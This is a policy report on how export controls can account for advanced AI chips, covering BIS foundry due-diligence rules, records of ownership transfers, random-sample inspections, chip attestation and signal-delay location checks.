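The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also changed the rules for foundries, and it explains why customers had been able to deceive them. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the export limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package. Contracts could also forbid a foundry from studying a customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

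The rule therefore relies more on facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can get the final package's transistor count from the packaging company. Logic chips made with processes of about 16 nanometers or below are now presumed to be restricted AI chips unless BIS trusts the designer or a qualifying packaging company confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors. BIS began with lists of 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies.

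Designers that are not on the list can qualify temporarily as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no Chinese parent company. They must give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS every quarter. Each report includes the designer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold. The foundry also fills in a vetting form with warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that these checks add to foundries' existing duties.

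Sophgo could not qualify under this system because it is based in China. A front company in an allied country might qualify, and catching one depends largely on how well foundries investigate new customers. The temporary status was due to narrow in April 2026, when designers would also have to apply for full approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026.

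The quarterly reports fall far short of a production count. They cover authorized designers but not approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent company and Amazon, so they omit most of the world's AI chips. They also give quantities sold, but not the numbers of wafers started, dies scrapped or dies in storage. The foundry already has most of this information, so extending the reports would be more a legal and commercial problem than a technical one.

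BIS has since tightened the rules again. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to establish how powerful a design is, and designers have to prove that their chips comply. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result, which could affect phones, televisions and cars. Stricter checks meant to catch a few false customers can evidently disrupt a lot of ordinary trade.

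### Could a manufacturer hide production?

Export rules assume that the foundry is trying to comply. A treaty would also have to deal with a government that helps its own foundries to cheat. For the three ways a state might make chips in secret, Baker's hypothetical treaty has these checks:

| Way to hide production | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Underreport the output of declared machines | Put instruments on the machines or their power supply; look for unexplained purchases of materials; watch what leaves the site |
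| Run undeclared machines inside a declared plant | Search the plant; compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms; track purchases of machines; watch what enters and leaves |
| Build an undeclared plant | Look for construction with satellites and other intelligence; track suppliers' sales; demand access to suspicious sites |

The checks overlap, so a cheater has to beat several of them. A plant that secretly doubled its output would need more materials, run its machines longer and have more goods to get past the gate. Baker considers instruments on the machines and the combined checks for undeclared machines among the most reliable parts of the system, able to catch at least 90% of attempts.

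Watching the gate is probably less reliable for chips than it was for missiles. Under Cold War treaties, inspectors stationed at missile factories looked for objects the size of a truck. The 30,000 doubtful dies in the earlier yield example would fit on 500 wafers. Foundries carry wafers in boxes of 25, so those wafers would fill 20 boxes, which would fit in one van. Inspectors would have to examine much smaller packages, and the foundry would worry about exposing its trade secrets.

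Later assessments are fairly optimistic about monitoring known plants. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include foundry inspections among ten verification methods and say inspectors could use them to establish how many chips a plant makes. They classify these inspections as needing the host country's permission. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips from the factory to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

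Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a secret foundry able to make the most advanced AI chips. Such a plant is too large and complex, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for these chips. They expect this to remain true for the next few years. Under their proposed regime, a government that refused to let anyone monitor a plant would have to stop production there.

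Their conclusion depends on how much computing power an agreement allows. If AI developers learn to build dangerous systems with less of it, a violator could manage with fewer or simpler chips from a smaller plant, which would be easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, the plant would be easier to find than the data center that used its chips.

They also leave out legal and political obstacles, which may matter more than concealment. Satellites can show that a foundry exists, but its output remains uncertain without access to the site or its records. For example, estimates of Huawei's production, part of which comes from Chinese foundries, differ widely. Patel and colleagues put 2025 production at 805,000 Ascend chips and dismissed a reported figure of 200,000.

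## Recording sales and changes of ownership

A finished AI chip may change owners four or five times before anyone switches it on. The buyer and seller each have records of their sale, but nobody is responsible for combining these records into a single history of the chip. Accounting for chips after they leave the factory requires someone to do this.

### Who sells to whom

According to Avellar and Grunewald, some end customers buy directly from designers such as Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Supermicro, Dell or Lenovo, and others go through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, most of which are small firms scattered around the world.

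On the longest route, a chip goes from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and finally a cloud company, which rents it to customers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) notes that large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between Nvidia, the server builder and the buyer. Nvidia therefore probably knows its biggest customers fairly well, but it has much less reason to know who bought two servers from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after the distributors have sold the chips.

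### Keeping chips linked to servers and racks

The item listed on the invoice also changes as chips move through the supply chain. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack with 72 accelerators in 18 trays. A buyer's invoice may list one rack with one serial number, so the invoice alone would not identify the chips inside.

After a server builder links chip identifiers to a server's serial number, whoever assembles the rack has to make a second entry linking each tray or server to the rack. An auditor can then use a rack label to list the chips that should be inside, or trace a loose chip to the rack it came from.

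Suppose customs officers seize a single Nvidia chip in Hong Kong. Nvidia could tell them which server builder it had supplied, but that builder may have thousands of customers. If the builder had recorded which server each chip went into, the officers could find the invoice for that server and question the reseller named on it.

Smugglers seem to move chips outside their original servers. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese retailers advertising banned Nvidia chips in servers from Chinese manufacturers, which suggests that someone brought in the boards separately and assembled the machines in China. Records that list only server serial numbers could miss this, because the original server might still be in its declared data center without its accelerators.

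Ordinary repairs also break the links. One American supercomputing center recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 of these racks would swap about 324 accelerators a year. Each time, the technician has to replace the old identifier with the new one on the rack's list. The company that receives the faulty chip also has to log it. Otherwise, a chip that someone could still repair and sell is missing from every inventory.

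### Billing addresses and destinations

A seller sends the invoice to whoever pays, and the payer may be far from where the chips will run. A multinational company may pay for all its Asian data centers through one subsidiary. A distributor may buy servers that the factory ships straight to the distributor's customer. The seller's accounts department needs the billing address to collect the money but has little use for the chips' location.

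Nvidia's sales in Singapore show how misleading billing locations can be. Grunewald and Fist describe 18% of the company's 2024 revenue as exports to Singapore. They argue that Southeast Asia had too few AI companies to need so many chips, and that a reasonable share were probably meant for China. But Nvidia explained in its annual report that the 18% reflected where customers received their bills, and that goods shipped to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. This weakens their argument based on the size of the local AI industry, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

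Export rules require sellers to know where the buyer and its ultimate parent are based, as well as the delivery address. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license even for chips it receives elsewhere, a requirement that dates from November 2023. If a Chinese group's subsidiary paid from Singapore for servers going to Malaysia, the billing address would reveal neither the destination nor the Chinese parent. A useful sales record therefore needs separate fields for the payer, the owner, the owner's ultimate parent and the building where the chips will be installed.

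### The records that already exist

Companies and carriers already produce a lot of paperwork about AI chips, most of it for other purposes.

| Record | Who produces it | What it contains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application | The seller | Proposed buyer, product and quantity | Many sales need no license, and approved chips may never ship |
| Export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder | Parties, quantity and destination | Covers goods leaving the United States, without chip identifiers |
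| Shipping documents | The carrier, using the sender's description | Route, dates and declared contents | The sender may describe the contents falsely |
| Warehouse log | The receiving company | What arrived and what is in stock | Most buyers have no duty under US export rules to keep one |
| Data Center Validated End User report | An approved data center | Stock on site, twice a year | Covers only approved sites, and may no longer apply |

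The export filing is the closest thing to a central record. The exporter submits it electronically before the goods leave and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can consult it. However, TSMC makes most advanced accelerators in Taiwan, and manufacturers build many servers in Asia. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia has no US export filing, even though US export controls can still apply to it.

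Shipping documents cover the chips' journey, but they are easy to falsify. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese sellers have told journalists they relabel shipments as tea or toys. BIS has the authority to compare all these documents, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so.

Data Center Validated End Users come closest to having proper stock accounts, because they must keep inventory logs and submit half-yearly reports as conditions of their approval. Under this program, which opened in October 2024, BIS vets a data center in advance, and American exporters can then ship chips there without a separate license for each order.

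It is unclear whether the Data Center Validated End User program still exists. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set worldwide limits on chip exports but which BIS never enforced. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, says in one place that the new rule removed the program and in another that it removed only the program's caps. The program is three months older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have repealed the Diffusion Rule's changes to it and kept the original reporting duty.

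### The licensing changes of November 2026

The same rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), created new records in some of the places where BIS most needed them. It requires a license for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other high-risk countries, re-exports to them from other countries, and transfers within each of them. The requirement for transfers matters most for tracking ownership. If one Malaysian company sells restricted servers to another, the seller now generally has to apply to BIS first, whereas previously the sale might have left records only with the two companies.

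The exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, depends on reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, the company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips must report. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first were due on December 1. BIS should now learn of most lawful sales to and within the five countries through the licenses and reports.

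Smugglers will not apply for licenses, and they can move their business to an unlisted country, though the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip purchases.

Some of the new duties apply even when nobody sells or moves a chip. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. The new restriction on renting changes that for customers from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it applies even if the data center's current owner took no part in the original export. Data centers that operate as one network must count their combined capacity, so a provider cannot stay below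 the limit by splitting a customer's computing across linked sites. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

Data centers that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. BIS is accepting comments on the whole rule until January 19, so the details may change.

### Tracing a sample of chips through the paperwork

BIS or an auditor could make more use of existing paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald propose a documentation check in which an auditor picks exported chips at random and traces them from the manufacturer to the final building.

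The auditor first compares the license, or the exception that made one unnecessary, with the export filing, purchase order, invoice and the buyer's statement of intended use. The parties, quantities and destinations should all agree. The auditor then compares these details with the carrier's and the warehouse's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading. The exporter's own compliance staff, BIS or an outside auditor could run the check, though BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

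If 2% of a company's exported chips had been diverted, tracing a sample of 150 would give about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. But the auditor also has to notice that its papers are false. If the auditor misses nine out of ten forgeries, the chance of catching a diversion drops to about 26%. Getting one document from someone outside the deal may help more than adding 100 chips to the sample.

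Avellar and Grunewald rate the check's effectiveness as "low" because it is vulnerable to forgery. They use that rating for a method that can flag problems but that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat working alone. The adversaries they had in mind were state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. The rating is their judgment and is not based on a trial. They recommend combining the check with closer research into who owns each buyer.

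The method does not cover indirect sales, because following chips through layers of foreign resellers would require access to too many companies' records. Avellar and Grunewald see its main use as confirming that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Yet every diversion case that Epoch AI knew of by April 2026 involved middlemen.

### Proposals to record every change of owner

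Three proposals would extend the records past the first sale. They fit together, but their authors have worked them out in very different detail.

| Proposal | Who reports | What | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of owners | Not specified; BIS would keep the list | Serial numbers and owners | Not specified | Not specified |
| Duty to notify BIS | The owner before the transfer | Each item, its new owner and its new location | By the end of the month after the transfer | Fines for breaking export rules; possible trade blacklisting |
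| Last-holder liability | The last recorded holder | The chip itself, or proof of its transfer or destruction | When an auditor asks | Would need to be set |

Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to cover re-exports as well as exports from the United States. They concede that some foreign governments and re-exporters may not cooperate. A registry also needs regular updates, or its ownership records will soon be out of date.

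Grunewald and Fist have drafted a rule that could supply records of ownership changes, modeled on an existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras. An owner would have to notify BIS after transferring more than 100 controlled items within three months, if the transfer involved a foreign company or location. The report would be a spreadsheet with a row for each item, giving its serial number, product name and export category, whether the owner had declared it lost, and the dates of the transfer. It would list names, addresses and telephone numbers separately for the new owner and whoever runs the new location, so that billing addresses aren't confused with destinations.

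Under the draft, a change of location includes moving servers between two buildings of the same company and sending them away temporarily for testing. BIS could therefore keep a separate account for each building. Loans and leases do not count as changes of ownership, but moving a leased server to a new address would still count as a change of location.

The threshold needs more work because it refers to items in an export category that covers computers and boards containing restricted chips, so an "item" could be a single board or a complete machine. A company could transfer 800 chips without a report by selling 100 eight-chip servers, or 7,200 by selling 100 racks with 72 chips each. Counting accelerators, however they are packaged, would close this gap.

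The reporting deadline would also give a buyer enough time to ship the chips elsewhere before the sale is reported. An owner who sold chips on July 1 would have until August 31 to report the sale. Because the rule doesn't cover purely domestic transfers, a chip that a front company bought in Texas would enter the database only if someone reported exporting it.

A registry or notification duty does not settle who is responsible when a chip disappears. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US law, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" of the plan. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are themselves liable because US export law still applies to the chips after a sale.

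A last-holder rule, which Shavit suggested for an international chip directory, would shift the burden of proof from BIS to the company that last held the chip. The company would have to produce the chip or show that it had passed the chip on or destroyed it, and BIS would no longer have to show what the company knew. Grunewald and Fist point out that BIS can already impose civil penalties under US law without proving knowledge, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

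Such a rule would work only if both sides confirmed each transfer. A seller that could end its responsibility by filing a report could invent a buyer. If the seller stayed responsible until the buyer confirmed receipt, it would have a reason to make sure the buyer existed.

A buyer that legally exists but has no assets is harder to deal with. Grunewald and Fist estimate that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. If the last recorded holder of 2,000 H100s is a shell company, BIS has little hope of collecting a fine. Regulators could require a deposit from new buyers, or keep the seller partly liable for a time after the sale. Either would probably make sellers more careful, but would also make it harder for honest new companies to buy chips.

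### Objections to wider reporting

Grunewald and Fist expect the cost to companies to be minor. Large sellers probably track most of this information already and could automate the reports, and small distributors sell few enough chips to fill in the forms by hand. That seems right for a company like Nvidia, which earned about $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Their claim that BIS could run the system without more money is less convincing, since they also describe the agency as short of staff and its tools as antiquated. Under their draft, companies would email spreadsheets to BIS, and someone would still have to match millions of rows and investigate any mismatches.

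Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern. A complete registry would show how much computing power each AI company owned and where, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. The government could keep the registry confidential, as it already does with export filings for commercial and security reasons. Such protection has limits, however, and a House committee released records of chip license approvals in November 2026. A registry would also be a more attractive target for hackers than files scattered across companies.

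The present rules give sellers a reason to know as little as possible about their customers' customers, as Grunewald and Fist argue. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate strong signs of diversion. Sellers may object that they cannot control what happens after a resale, but a last-holder rule could leave careful sellers better off, since a confirmed transfer would end their responsibility for the chip unless they had ignored strong signs of diversion.

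The 100-item threshold is meant to spare universities and small businesses, but it would also spare some smugglers. In their model of smuggling in 2024, Grunewald and Fist assume that sellers in China each moved an average of between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. A seller at the bottom of that range would handle 51 in three months, well below the threshold even if BIS counted every chip. A reseller that supplied several such sellers would probably exceed the threshold, so BIS might still see the chips one step earlier. A lower threshold would catch more of this trade but would also bring many more reports from harmless buyers.

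Foreign jurisdiction is the hardest problem. BIS can fine a foreign company itself, but criminal cases may depend on extradition, and checking a company's books usually requires help from its government. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips through foreign owners may be impractical without formal agreements. Grunewald and Fist reply that distributors would report anyway, because BIS could put violators on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them. But a shell company created for one order has much less to lose from this than a distributor that hopes to buy next year's chips.

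For those cases, Grunewald and Fist propose paying whistleblowers 10–30% of any resulting penalty, as the US securities regulator does, and opening the program to foreigners because most violations probably happen abroad. The rewards could be large, since BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei. An employee who knows that a warehouse log is false could then earn more by reporting it than by keeping quiet.

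## Checking that declared chips are really in the data center

Sales records don't track chips after delivery. A company that received 5,000 accelerators in March can copy their serial numbers from the invoices into its September inventory, and the inventory will match the vendor's records even if the company no longer has the chips. Someone other than the owner therefore has to check whether the chips are still in the building.

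Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there, so inspectors need a good list. Without a list, they can still notice a gross mismatch, such as a building far too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds.

Two studies from 2026 compare ways of checking. Avellar and Grunewald rate methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a policy research center at Georgetown University, judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The two studies disagree about some of them:

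| Method | What the checker examines | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Meets all of CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips and labels in the racks | High | Yes |
| Remote video | Live pictures of the racks | Medium | No |
| Short-notice return | Named chips that the owner sends in | High | No |
| Signal delay, with attestation | Replies from powered-on chips | High | Yes |

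Return requests and delay measurements are new to export enforcement, so their high ratings are predictions.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can rarely examine every chip in a large data center, so they pick some at random. Suppose a share f of the listed chips is missing. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − f, and the chance that n chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)^n. Therefore:

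chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detecting that chips are missing. The last column is for the case where the owner has replaced every missing chip with a substitute and inspectors recognize only half of the substitutes they examine.

| Share of chips missing | Checks if inspectors recognize every substitute | Checks if they recognize half |
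|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The numbers in the middle column are roughly three divided by the missing share. The size of the data center hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks are about as informative among 100,000 chips as among 20,000. In a smaller center, inspectors need somewhat fewer checks because they never examine the same chip twice. If 4 of a site's 4,000 chips were missing, they would still need to check 2,108, more than half the total. Random checks can therefore detect large losses with little work, but small losses take many more checks to find.

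The formula assumes that inspectors can draw any chip on the list. If the owner declares one hall off limits, the chips supposedly in that hall cannot be selected, and the calculation does not apply to them. The same happens if the owner chooses which racks to open. Inspectors should therefore draw the identifiers themselves and reveal them as late as possible.

It also assumes that the checks are independent, but a smuggler is likely to take whole servers, so chips in the same server would go missing together. If inspectors opened 38 eight-chip servers and read every chip, they would record 304 checks, but in that case only 38 would be independent. With 1% of the servers gone, their chance of discovering that any were missing would be 32%, not 95%. Checking one chip in each of 299 servers is better, although it takes longer.

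Losses may also be concentrated at one site. Suppose a cloud company lists 100,000 chips, with 5,000 at each of 20 sites, and has secretly sold 1,000 chips from one of them. A random sample of 300 from the whole list has a 95% chance of including a missing chip, wherever the losses are. But inspectors on a limited travel budget might visit five sites and check 60 chips at each. They would then have a one in four chance of visiting the site with the missing chips, and counting every chip at the five sites would not raise it.

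Dividing the sample among all the sites (stratified sampling) avoids this. Making 15 checks at each of the 20 sites keeps the total at 300. At the site with the losses, a fifth of the chips are missing, so 15 checks have about a 96% chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

Stratifying matters even more for small sites. If a company with 100,000 chips keeps 200 of them in a small branch, a random sample of 300 will include, on average, less than one chip from that branch. The company could sell half the branch's chips with only a 26% chance of detection. Checking 15 chips at the branch would almost certainly reveal the sale. Auditors can set a minimum number of checks for every site and add more where they think diversion is more likely, but sending people to every site is expensive.

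### On-site inspection

In the inspections Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first sends the inspectors its export license, its list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the logs of incoming and outgoing shipments, and the names of everyone who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the company's list and with whatever BIS has on file. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, and write a report that lists any discrepancies.

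A visit gives inspectors the best chance to notice things they weren't told to look for, such as a dusty server with no cables. It is also the most expensive method. If it takes five minutes to find a rack, slide out a server and read one chip's number, checking 299 chips takes about 25 hours, and a customer may have to stop work on each server. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has already raised suspicion.

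The main weakness of an inspection is that the owner can prepare for it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged an inspection with replicas and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. Besides testing equipment and examining labels, inspectors should therefore check each person's credentials against the names they received beforehand, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

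An owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips for the day, which is harder to do if the visit is unannounced. The US Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes on-site audits only as "periodic". Unannounced visits are harder to arrange abroad, where inspectors may need help from a foreign government, but a seller or BIS could make access a condition of the export.

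### Remote video

Video lets an auditor look at racks without traveling. Fixed cameras can monitor the chips continuously, or an employee can walk through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions.

Nuclear and weapons inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The IAEA has cameras in tamper-indicating housings that watch nuclear material between visits. In Iraq, a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that each camera in a data center should hold a cryptographic certificate, so that the auditor can confirm which device sent the pictures. They also suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that the second camera records anyone who covers the first. They found that cameras of the IAEA's standard are not on sale, and they could not confirm that the best commercial model they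 identified records its location.

Cameras would cost less than repeated visits, but someone has to install them, and data centers may not want them near customers' equipment. A live video walkthrough requires no installation. The auditor asks an employee to hold up a code, turn around, open a particular server or show a random set of serial numbers. Because the employee cannot know the requests in advance, the data center cannot substitute an old recording.

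The main weakness is that a cheat could use AI to generate video of an imaginary data center in real time and substitute it for the camera's feed. Unpredictable requests make this harder, but video generation is improving quickly, so requests that work this year may not work next year. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items, so a cheat would have to deceive both sensors at once.

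Even genuine video shows only the outside of a chip or server. An auditor in Washington cannot easily tell a working accelerator from a good replica in Kuala Lumpur, so video is probably better used as a follow-up to an earlier visit. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET report's three authors, tells Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that video falls short on security.

### Asking for named chips back

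BIS could inspect a sample of chips without visiting data centers. It would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and send it back. BIS would investigate any chip that arrived late or not at all, or showed signs of tampering.

Data centers already replace chips that fail, so Avellar and Grunewald expect a few extra removals to be a small burden. BIS could lend owners a replacement while a chip is away. The burden may be greater with newer systems such as Nvidia's GB200, in which two accelerators share a board with another processor. To return one chip, the owner would have to remove the whole board.

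The embassies would bear much of the cost, since they would need secure storage and people who can tell a real H100 from a fake. A sample large enough to detect a 1% loss would contain 299 chips, worth about $9 million at $30,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting at a few posts in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The method lets an expert handle and test the chip without the owner present, but the expert does not see where the chip came from. An owner might move the right label onto another chip or send a replica. A chip that was in China on Monday might also reach Singapore by Wednesday, although requiring owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL would make it harder to hide where the parcel was sent from.

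Feldgoise says that "mail-in inspections" also fail on security, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective. The method is probably better at catching a company that has sold its chips for good than one that can get them back. A smuggler who has sold 2,000 accelerators to buyers in several Chinese cities would have trouble recovering a particular one in two days, while a company that runs its own secret data center across the border would find it much easier.

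### Attestation by powered-on chips

Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with its secret key, removes the need to read labels. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures but cannot create them. The check has three steps:

1. A computer run by the checker sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
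3. The checker's computer verifies the signature with the chip's public key.

Because the number is new each time, an owner cannot reuse an old reply. Companies already use attestation for ordinary security. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, notes that Nvidia sells attestation as part of its confidential computing protection and that big cloud providers use it to check their systems.

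Attestation takes little effort because software performs it, so a checker could challenge every chip in a building several times a day instead of sampling. Challenging all of an owner's chips at nearly the same moment would also expose a chip borrowed from one site to be counted again at another. Many owners may still prefer occasional visits, because some data centers are "air-gapped", meaning not connected to outside networks. An inspector could run the challenge inside such a building.

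The method depends on the key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, which would let another device impersonate the chip. They propose identifying each chip by measuring small differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Identifying chips in a registry of millions would be much harder because many more of them would be nearly alike.

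A valid signature also doesn't show how far away the chip is. A chip in Shenzhen can sign a number and send the result through a server in Malaysia, and the signature will still be valid. The checker has to time the reply to detect this.

### Estimating location from signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so each millisecond of waiting allows for at most 150 kilometers of distance:

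greatest possible distance in kilometers = 150 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a chip is declared to be in a data center in southern Malaysia, and a trusted computer in Singapore, called a landmark server, sends it a challenge. If a signed reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometers of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. The checker can therefore rule out China, though it doesn't know the chip's exact location.

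The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because light moves through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If a checker allowed for these delays to calculate a tighter limit, an owner with a faster connection than the checker assumed could make a chip seem closer than it was. Using the full speed of light avoids this problem because no connection can be faster.

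A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a congested network. An owner could also slow the replies on purpose to hide where the chip is. Checkers would therefore have to require a fast reply and investigate repeated slow ones, so they would sometimes visit honest owners with poor connections.

The method works best when the landmark server is close to the chip and the border is far away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives the precision as about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. Guaranteeing that precision from the speed of light alone would require a reply within about half a millisecond, so the server would need to be in or very near the same city as the chip. Malaysia is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply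 in under a millisecond to rule out China.

GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the think tank where Grunewald works, concludes that delay measurements are much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement, and harder to falsify.

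Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a full system would not need an entirely new network. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million. Using 100 to 500 landmark servers, at roughly $25,000 each per year, would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The upper figure is about the price of 400 accelerators, which is very little compared with the value of the trade the system is meant to protect.

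CSET calls the cost of such a system "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and conditions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements in any of them. This is a strong result, but it depends on the range of conditions simulated. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious chips, and warns that people have paid too little attention to the serious shortcomings of delay measurements.

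Someone can defeat this method, like attestation, by copying a chip's key into another device. If that device is near the landmark server, it can answer quickly while the real chip is in use in China. An attacker who took control of a landmark server could also report false times. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers around high-risk places and a registry that ties each chip to a declared site, so that a false reply has to agree with more than one measurement.

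### Chips in transit or in storage

Attestation and delay measurements cannot verify a chip between the factory and installation, because without power or a network connection it cannot respond to a challenge. Many smugglers divert chips during this period. Transformer reports that investigations have found smuggling typically happens in transit, on established trade routes.

The number of chips in boxes can be very large. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Landmark servers could not have located any of these chips, but a warehouse inspection could have counted the boxes.

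A registry can narrow the gap by setting a deadline. If the seller records that 1,000 chips left for Malaysia on June 1 and the buyer has to connect them by September 1, any chips that have not connected by then need an explanation. The buyer may have had trouble getting electricity, or may have sold the chips in June. A missed deadline is therefore evidence of possible diversion, but the deadline cannot stop a diversion, and a smuggler has three months before anyone asks about the chips.

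Someone has to be responsible for noticing when a chip fails to respond, and it is easy to lose track of who that is when chips change hands. CSET recommends that one organization, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, know each chip's intended location throughout its life. It would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest when it reports where they went.

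US authorities have also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to an August 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. The shipments included products from Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD.

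A tracker has its own battery, so it can report from a truck or warehouse where the chips have no power. But it follows the package or equipment in which officials hid it, so they lose track of the chips if smugglers find the tracker or move the chips to new boxes. Officials also have to choose the shipments in advance, which makes trackers more useful for gathering evidence about a suspected route than for accounting for all chips. Trackers could still help test the records. If a tracked crate ends up in Shenzhen while the buyer's warehouse log lists it in Singapore, investigators know the log is false.

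### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has built a version of these checks for its customers, called Fleet Intelligence. The tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

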